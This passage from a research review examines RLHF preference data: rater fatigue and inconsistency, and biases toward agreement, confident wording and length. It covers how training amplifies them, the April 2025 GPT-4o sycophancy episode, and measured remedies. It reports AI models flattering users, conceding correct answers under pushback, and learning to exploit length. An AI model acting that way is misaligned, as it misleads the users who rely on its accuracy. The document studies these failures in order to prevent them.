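| Falling attention | The rater takes less care as a session goes on and recovers after a rest | Questions with known answers, spread at random through the session |
| Drift | The rater's standards move over weeks, even with enough rest | Old items, hidden among new ones weeks later |
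| No stable preference | The rater has no settled view and makes up an answer each time | The same items after a few days' rest, some of them in different words |
| Emotional strain | Distressing work changes what the rater favours | Each rater's judgements, with a record of hours worked and disturbing material seen |

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues note that a rater's task is often unfamiliar at first and repetitive afterwards, so the rater may be learning and tiring at the same time. If accuracy stays level, gains from practice may be hiding a loss of attention. Giving some raters a long break would help to separate the two effects, since rest relieves tiredness but shouldn't undo practice.

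Drift is hard to detect without repeated items because the learner's outputs change too. A rater who approves fewer answers in June than in May may have become stricter or may have seen worse answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Repeated items also help distinguish drift from the lack of a settled preference. A rater who has become stricter will mostly score old items lower the second time, while a rater with no settled view will raise scores about as often as lower them.

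### The same answer, scored twice

Widely used preference datasets rarely include the same person's answers to a repeated question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI models' answers on a 100-point scale. Of 683 pairs of scores that one person had given to nearly the same content, they counted 136 (19.9%) as inconsistent because the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

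These numbers do not measure retest agreement, which is how often a rater repeats a judgement when shown the same item again. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 exact repeats because their scores differed, and they acknowledge that they cannot estimate base rates from such a selection. In another 71 of the 136 pairs, the two answers were not identical, so some may have deserved different scores. An appendix reports a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, but those pairs seem to be matched by prompt alone, in which case they would include different answers to the same question.

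Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 exact repeats by probable cause. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no opinion and answered only because the task required it. All 18 repeats involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries fell into this group. They classed another 14 as preferences people constructed on the spot. For example, someone scored a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. They attributed four to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view.

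They inferred these causes from the content, without asking the raters. A tired person who moved the slider at random could leave the same record as a person with no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation. But a rater who passes a check may still be inattentive an hour later.

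The rating scale may have caused some of the inconsistency. A person may be unsure what number a polite greeting deserves but still reliably prefer it to a rude reply. Ghafouri and colleagues expect stable preferences in many comparisons where one answer is clearly better. The PRISM results are therefore stronger evidence against scores than against the comparisons that most RLHF pipelines use.

### Choosing between two answers, three days apart

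*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, examines whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, with one answer written with access to personal facts about them and the other without. They said which answer they would rather receive, and whether it was much better or only slightly better. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

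People who had called an answer much better chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), and those who had called it slightly better did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The researchers used only the "much better" choices to train and test their reward model. That was a sensible precaution, but with so few comparisons the 15-point difference could be chance. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the true value of the overall rate, measured at 68%, could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%. Because the comparisons came from only ten people, the real range is wider.

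A person who agrees with themselves 68% of the time sounds unreliable, especially as two different raters agreed about 73% of the time in the InstructGPT project. But the participants' scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may have been a retreat to a tie, not a reversal. The Bradley-Terry formula, which turns choices into rewards, also expects some inconsistency. If someone chooses answer A with probability p on each occasion, then

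P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 - p)²

With p at 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The result therefore matches what would happen if every participant picked their favourite four times in five. A reward model can learn from such raters, and the formula would give a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, between the two answers.

Retests can also show whether a 75% preference for A comes from consistent raters who disagree with each other or from raters who are all inconsistent. Consistent raters would always repeat their choices, while raters who each pick A 75% of the time would repeat theirs 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

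The participants were not obviously tired on either day, so their inconsistency is better evidence of weak preferences than of fatigue. It may not be typical of RLHF. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, whereas these participants judged how a chatbot had used facts about their own lives, and the researchers had chosen pairs in which those facts made a substantial difference.

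Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports a similar figure for more ordinary comparisons. Five people chose between two answers, then repeated a tenth of the items a week later, with a self-agreement of 0.73. Du also reports that the quality of their work fell by 0.08 an hour. This would be direct evidence of fatigue in preference rating, but Du does not define quality when giving the result. The paper also promotes a rival method, which did better on both measures, so the figures need independent confirmation.

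### Changes over a session and over weeks

Other annotation tasks provide more detailed records of people's work over time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, the students worked through seven batches over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

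The researchers looked for signs that the students were on "autopilot", giving tweet after tweet the same label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly from the fifth batch onward, when agreement was falling most steeply.

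Runs of the same label can also lengthen without any lapse in attention, because their length depends on how common each label is. In the released dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets arrived in random order in those proportions, even a perfectly attentive student's average run would be 1/(1 - 0.15² - 0.42² - 0.43²), or about 1.6. The later averages are only a little higher. A batch with more negative and neutral tweets could account for much of the increase, though perhaps not for all the longest runs.

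The students' median time per tweet also fell as they went on, from about 20 seconds to under 9. But most of the speedup came before agreement dropped, and they had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first and last labels. The students spread the later batches over more days, apparently because of deadlines and the end of term. Abdulmumin and colleagues regard scheduling as an important cause of the decline, but the gaps were longest in the last batches, so it is hard to separate the effect of scheduling from that of weariness with the project. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side and discussing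 it.

The study suggests that a small team can start with excellent agreement and lose much of it within weeks, and that an overall figure (0.76 here) does not show the decline. It is less clear whether the same would happen to raters making comparisons, because most of the students' disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and a shift in that boundary need not change how someone ranks two tweets.

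*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) provides very little evidence for the often useful rule of thumb that annotators tire after about an hour. Henley and Piorkowski write in their conclusion that annotators began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they present no measurements of fatigue. Their experiment compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet. Ten employees of a large technology company, only two of whom had labelled data before, used each tool for 25 minutes to judge lines from a chatbot's conversations with customers. Nobody labelled for more than 50 minutes, although the whole session lasted about 75. Every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, which suggests that they were still learning.

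*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and tiredness, but it uses only simulated annotators, and simulations cannot fill this gap.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

A developer might leave out raters who are less consistent than others. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

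For this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided that by the variation expected among the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. But because the ratio doesn't compare answers to the same question asked twice, careful judgement can also raise it. If five privacy prompts range from harmless to dangerous, a careful rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and that spread would push up the ratio.

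The raters with low ratios were also stricter, with harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those of the raters with high ratios. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the shift in the average that filtering causes, but if the two groups are the same size, removing one moves the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points. Filtering raters this way also removes the more permissive half. That might be a reasonable safety policy, but it is a choice about how strict to be, and a developer cannot tell from the ratio which half is right.

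The reversals came from a simulation in which panels of five raters voted on each prompt. According to an appendix, panels of low-ratio raters reversed the verdict of panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of high-ratio raters did so on 11. Some close votes will flip whenever the panel changes, so a fair test would also remove half the raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

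The study's test of wording is better evidence of unstable judgement. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. Two of the pairs, one about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and one about finding security flaws in an app, had similar shares of these large differences, 24.2% and 22.2%. Yet the average score for the reactor request fell from 79.6 to 64.7 when it was reworded, while the average for the app request rose only from 48.2 to 49.3. Individual raters were about equally unstable on both requests, but their changes on the app request largely cancelled out in the average.

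### Random errors and one-sided errors

The same distinction determines how much harm a tired rater can do. Suppose 55% of attentive raters prefer answer A to answer B, and then a fifth of the labels are wrong.

| The affected fifth | Share of labels for A | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 55% | 0.20 |
| Becomes random | 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54% | 0.16 |
| Always favours B | 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 0% = 44% | -0.24 |

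Random labels weaken the preference for A but can't reverse it on average, however many there are. The lead over an even split shrinks from 5 points to 4. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the developers would need about 56% more of them. This supports the expectation of Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues that fatigue would increase the number of labels a project needs.

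Labels that always favour B can reverse the order, and collecting more of them only makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. If 55% of attentive raters prefer A, a little over 9% of the labels is enough to do this, because 55% of the remaining 91% is about 50%. A stronger preference is harder to overturn. If 75% of attentive raters prefer A, a third of the labels would have to be ones that always favour B just to bring the two level.

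Tired raters can make random or one-sided errors, depending on the shortcuts they take. Always clicking the left-hand answer adds random labels if the software shuffles the two sides, but choosing the longer or more confident-sounding answer to save effort adds one-sided errors. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues suspected that their raters took a similar shortcut, preferring copied summaries partly because these were quicker to check. None of the studies of repeated judgements tested whether raters favour such answers more as they tire, although this would matter more than a modest fall in accuracy.

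### The rater-strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress can push raters' errors in one direction. They suggest that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that acknowledge a person's feelings and then suggest a way forward. If many raters work under the same conditions, they may all shift this way, and a model trained on their choices would learn to favour immediate comfort and validation too.

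The paper does not test whether strain on raters affects preference data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have seen large volumes of violent and abusive material with little psychological support. It says strain could reach preference data if the same workers move between moderation and preference rating, or if preference rating itself includes prompts about abuse and self-harm. It also says that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited", and that public sources do not establish whether strain from one kind of work carries over to the other.

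Their mathematics generalises the table above. If strain affects a share f of the labels and changes the probability of choosing an answer by δ on those labels, the overall probability changes by f × δ. In one of their examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 points, which moves an even split to 53% and creates a reward gap of about 0.12. Training can then enlarge the effect. In an idealised version of the final stage of RLHF, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

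Shared working conditions would also make the error harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, their judgements carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The correlation makes any estimate of the bias less certain, though it does not cause the bias. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters or shown that strain changes their preferences.

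The most direct test would check whether raters increasingly favour validating answers as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records of individual raters could run it, and they would have to rule out changes in the mix of prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose tests on public models, which should show the pattern more strongly in conversations about crisis or loneliness than in neutral ones. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, a company might deliberately train its assistant to be comforting in a crisis. Stable rater preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

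### Has an older finding returned?

The annoyed teachers in the study by Cakmak and colleagues are the closest precedent here for tired raters, though the study did not show that their answers got worse. Cobot's users are a poor precedent, because the researchers attributed their fading feedback to satisfaction and changing tastes. Later research on preference raters has not convincingly shown that tired raters give worse answers either. The effect is still plausible, but there is no good measurement of it from before or after 2020.

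Inconsistent judgement is better documented, but its history is mainly outside interactive machine learning. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several issues many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same question months apart. They present their work as bringing sixty years of behavioural science to RLHF, and their related-work review does not discuss live teaching.

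The other papers have similar roots. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues rely mostly on survey methodology, which already had the word "straightlining" for repeatedly choosing the same response. They also cite a 2020 review of interactive reinforcement learning among several works that mention fatigue, so the two fields were not entirely separate. Abdulmumin and colleagues build on research into crowdsourced labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk on studies of annotator bias and the psychology of emotion. These researchers mostly applied what was known about survey respondents and paid annotators, rather than rediscovering a result about people teaching machines.

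Checking for inconsistency can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between an original and its repeat so that raters don't just remember their answer. To measure tiredness too, developers could place some repeats near the start of a shift and others near the end, and compare how often raters changed their answers.

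## Rater biases that became model behaviour, 2022–2026

If one rater would score two answers 5 and 4, another 3 and 2, and a third 4.6 and 4.4, all three would choose the first answer in a comparison. Comparisons therefore remove general generosity, such as the positive bias of live teachers, and differences in how widely raters spread their scores.

A rater's generosity cancels out in a comparison only if the rater adds the same amount to both answers. Suppose a correction deserves a 3 and an agreeable but wrong answer deserves a 2.5, and the rater adds 1 to any answer that agrees with the user. The wrong answer now wins by 3.5 to 3. If the rater also adds 2 to both answers out of generosity, the wrong answer still wins, by 5.5 to 5, because the extra 2 doesn't change the gap between them.

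### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters' choices encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features stayed the same.

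No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. Using all 23 features, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. But GPT-4 may have mislabelled some features, and the associations could reflect something that none of the 23 features captured.

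Sharma and colleagues also ran a direct test with 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistaken user and one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers had no internet access and had not stated the misconception themselves, so those who chose the false answer may have been fooled rather than pleased by it. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by picking each agreeing answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

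The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, made similar mistakes. It preferred an answer that agreed with the user's misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. This gap suggests that much of the 95% reflects a preference for detailed, persuasive answers, and not only for agreement.

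Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. However, Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons cannot be the only cause.

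Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, revisited the question at Meta with a stricter definition. Because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, they recorded both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They examined three collections of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' data; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from competing models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values.

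| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

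Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery, but as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model could still learn from these cases that agreement is good in general. The preference also depends on who is judging. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured validation, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

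A language model did the grading and matched people's judgements in about 92% of checks. An 8% error rate is large compared with a difference of 1.5 points, but repeating the grading with each of two other models gave differences in the same direction, and the smallest was again in Community Alignment.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Across 1,500 answers, separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality from 1 to 5, rated assertiveness, and marked errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the true number of errors.

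Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which could just mean that good answers sound confident. The missed errors are stronger evidence of bias, because the researchers deliberately changed the tone and checked the facts separately.

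Hosking and colleagues collected scores for individual answers, so they did not measure how raters' bias toward assertive answers affects comparisons. There is little reason to expect a comparison to remove the bias when one answer sounds surer than the other. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker, and they call it preliminary. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, but the two models differ in much besides RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

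### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced a length bias from the preference data to the trained model. They used human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), users' votes on technical answers (Stack), and preferences generated by a language model (RLCD). They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
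|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for length, but the model trained on their choices had the largest increase in answer length. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model's training. The reward model had difficulty learning most comparisons, and its predictions for them stayed close to 50/50. Its few confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when that was wrong. On WebGPT, it identified the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time, enough to achieve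 about half of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

Other kinds of machine learning have the same problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which image classifiers exaggerated the links between gender and activity in their training photographs.

A longer answer may contain more useful information. Singhal and colleagues tested how much rewarding length alone could achieve by replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the original in 56% of cases, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges may have favoured length themselves, but the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer on average than the length-trained model's answers. Training for length apparently improved something else too, perhaps by making the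 answers more descriptive.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

If raters prefer one kind of response 55% of the time (an invented figure), the model can come to favour it much more strongly, because training optimises for reward rather than for matching the raters' percentages. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this happens when users state a false belief.

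1. Raters compare answers that agree with the false belief with answers that correct it, and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Pairs in which both answers agree, or both correct, cannot create a gap in reward between agreement and correction.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns 55% into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, in favour of agreement.
3. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here s is the strength of optimisation, which is 1 divided by the penalty for moving away from the original model. The odds of agreeing therefore rise by a factor of exp(0.20 × s).

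If the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the outcome depends heavily on s.

| Strength of optimisation, s | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

These figures describe an ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. High values of s are plausible, since the standard penalty in Singhal and colleagues' experiments was 0.04, equivalent to a strength of s = 25, though the effect of a given strength depends on the scale of the rewards.

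The growth also depends on the original model being somewhat uncertain, since optimisation can only shift probability between answers the model might already give. If its answers agree with the false belief once in a thousand times, even an optimisation strength of 10 raises this only to about seven in a thousand.

Weak optimisation can make a model agree less even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the effect depends on the average reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average gap in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 - 0.1 × 4.60, or about -0.09.

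Strong optimisation can make agreement less common even when agreeing answers score higher on average, because it gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the higher average and becomes more common at an optimisation strength of 0.5. At a strength of 1, it becomes less common because the rare correction that scores 3 gets more weight.

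Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited comparison data. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices poorly, a small bias towards agreement may not appear in the reward, and they construct a case in which the reward is biased against agreement.

They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The corrections had the higher average reward on most questions, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30–40%.

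Next they used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. A larger N produced more sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on answers from a different model, so the gaps predicted how sycophancy would change in a model they were not measured on. But the experiment started with finished reward models, so it cannot show how much of their bias came from raters.

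The split between questions may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed results. Two of their three kinds of sycophancy declined when they optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model with best-of-N sampling, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. If a reward model rewards agreement on some prompts and correction on others, the overall change will depend on the mix of prompts.

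Why raters favour agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a supportive answer may feel better even to a rater who does not share the user's belief, or that the rater may hold the same misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, reward models trained on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts should be more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' judgements. This is still a conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters, who are real users, strongly prefer answers that validate invalid claims about morals or relationships, which fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to test it.

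### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

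An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives agreeing answers 0.3 less reward than corrections, and the thumbs ratings give them 0.5 more. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, agreeing answers get 0.22 less reward overall. If its share falls to 60%, they get 0.02 more, and further training pushes the model towards agreement. OpenAI did not publish the real weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI's shorter post from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

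OpenAI's standard evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release checks tested for it. It launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

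The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal. If people approve of agreeable answers, a test based on their approval will favour a sycophantic model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

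OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect across 14 models. When they placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but the result shows that a model can become more sycophantic after training, without new feedback from raters.

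### Did single ratings undo what comparisons had fixed?

Users who give a thumbs-up are rating one answer by itself, so their general generosity no longer cancels out. This could matter if generous and strict users tend to receive different kinds of answers. Suppose two equally large groups of users have no preference between warm and plain answers. The generous group approves of 90% of answers and receives warm ones 80% of the time, perhaps because its members ask for personal advice. The strict group approves of 50% and receives warm answers 20% of the time.

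| | Warm answers | Plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from generous users | 90% | 90% |
| Approval from strict users | 50% | 50% |
| Approval from everyone | 82% | 58% |

A reward model that cannot distinguish the groups will learn that warmth raises approval by 24 percentage points, even though no user prefers it. If the same users compared a warm and a plain answer to the same prompt, they would split evenly. A developer could correct for each user's usual rating or for the topic, but OpenAI did not say whether it had.

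Single ratings can bring back a problem that comparisons had removed, but OpenAI's reports do not show that this happened with GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that users prefer agreeable answers, a preference that comparisons would also record. OpenAI's user trials already included side-by-side comparisons, thumbs ratings and usage patterns, and they did not reveal the model's sycophancy. Chatbot Arena's votes are also comparisons, and they favour validation even for some invalid claims. Replacing the thumbs ratings with comparisons by the same users would probably not have been enough to prevent the sycophancy.

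### Remedies and their measured effects

Singhal and colleagues tested the widest range of remedies, all aimed at length. They balanced the training pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. They also added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beat an answer to a different prompt, which rewards relevance. Other remedies changed the final stage of training by deducting reward for length or tripling the penalty for moving away from the original model. The last column shows how often simulated judges preferred the result to ordinary RLHF, so 50% would be a tie.

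| Remedy | Dataset | Tokens with ordinary RLHF | Tokens with the remedy | Preferred to ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs | Stack | 257 | 148 | 57% |
| Balanced pairs | RLCD | 94 | 82 | 44% |
| Added mismatched pairs | WebGPT | 230 | 139 | 49% |
| Added mismatched pairs | Stack | 257 | 256 | 58% |
| Added mismatched pairs | RLCD | 94 | 112 | 44% |
| Deduction for length | RLCD | 94 | 72 | 44% |
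| Larger penalty for change | WebGPT | 230 | 120 | 45% |

No remedy worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, balancing the pairs removed the link between length and reward but left the reward model barely better than guessing, with an accuracy of 52.6%. On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the link, from 0.67 to 0.62. Deducting reward for length made training fail on both WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, mismatched pairs made answers about 40% shorter with almost no loss in preference (49%), and rescaling the rewards during training did about as well, with answers of 128 tokens and the same preference rate. If the simulated judges favour length, the table understates how well the remedies that shortened answers worked.

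To reduce sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues began each conversation the reward model scored with an exchange in which the user asked for the truth and the assistant agreed to provide it. Selecting answers with this version produced less sycophancy than selecting them with the ordinary reward model, but a better reward model could in principle reduce it much further. In a test on the hardest misconceptions, they told a model to be sycophantic and used a reward model to choose the best of 4,096 answers. The chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model, and about 25% of the time with an ideal one that always ranked truthful answers highest.

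Shapira and colleagues propose deducting reward for agreement when the user's belief is false. They prove that the right deduction stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. In the example that began with 20% agreement, the deduction would be 0.20, equal to the gap. They did not train a model this way, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar deduction reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and strong optimisation may produce forms of agreement that the detector misses.

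Another option is to replace human judgements with written rules or judgements by other models, and Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this. But a model acting as judge can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then used these to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down the same values. They deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

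Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend recruiting more representative raters and reweighting comparisons so that models are not rewarded for agreeing with users who are wrong. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters as a partial remedy for the influence of confident wording on ratings. Neither paper measures how much these changes would help.

### Were these biases known before 2017?

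The early studies of live teaching did not find that teachers favoured agreement with the user, confident wording or length. Most could not have found this, because learners such as Sophie and the virtual dog did not express opinions or write sentences. Cobot did talk, and User M strongly preferred roll calls, but Cobot was supposed to learn that kind of preference. A preference becomes a bias only when developers want raters to judge something else, such as accuracy.

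The closest precedent is the reluctance of some of Sophie's players to give negative feedback. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour supportive or face-saving answers, which would be a similar kind of politeness. But the players were being kind to the learner, while raters who favour agreement choose answers that are kind to the user.

Knox and Stone's wandering robots are a precedent for how optimisation turns a small surplus of reward into bad behaviour. Unlike the robots, a language model that receives one score for each answer cannot collect the surplus repeatedly, so Knox and Stone's remedy has no counterpart in language-model training.

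The later researchers also came to these biases from other starting points. Sharma and colleagues were testing a worry that others had raised in 2021 and 2022 about language models, and Hosking and colleagues drew on studies of how accents and speaking styles affect a speaker's credibility. Singhal and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's 2009 paper on TAMER, but only as an early example of learning from human feedback. Developers could have learned from the earlier work that people's feedback is biased and that a learner will exploit the bias, but not which answers raters would favour.

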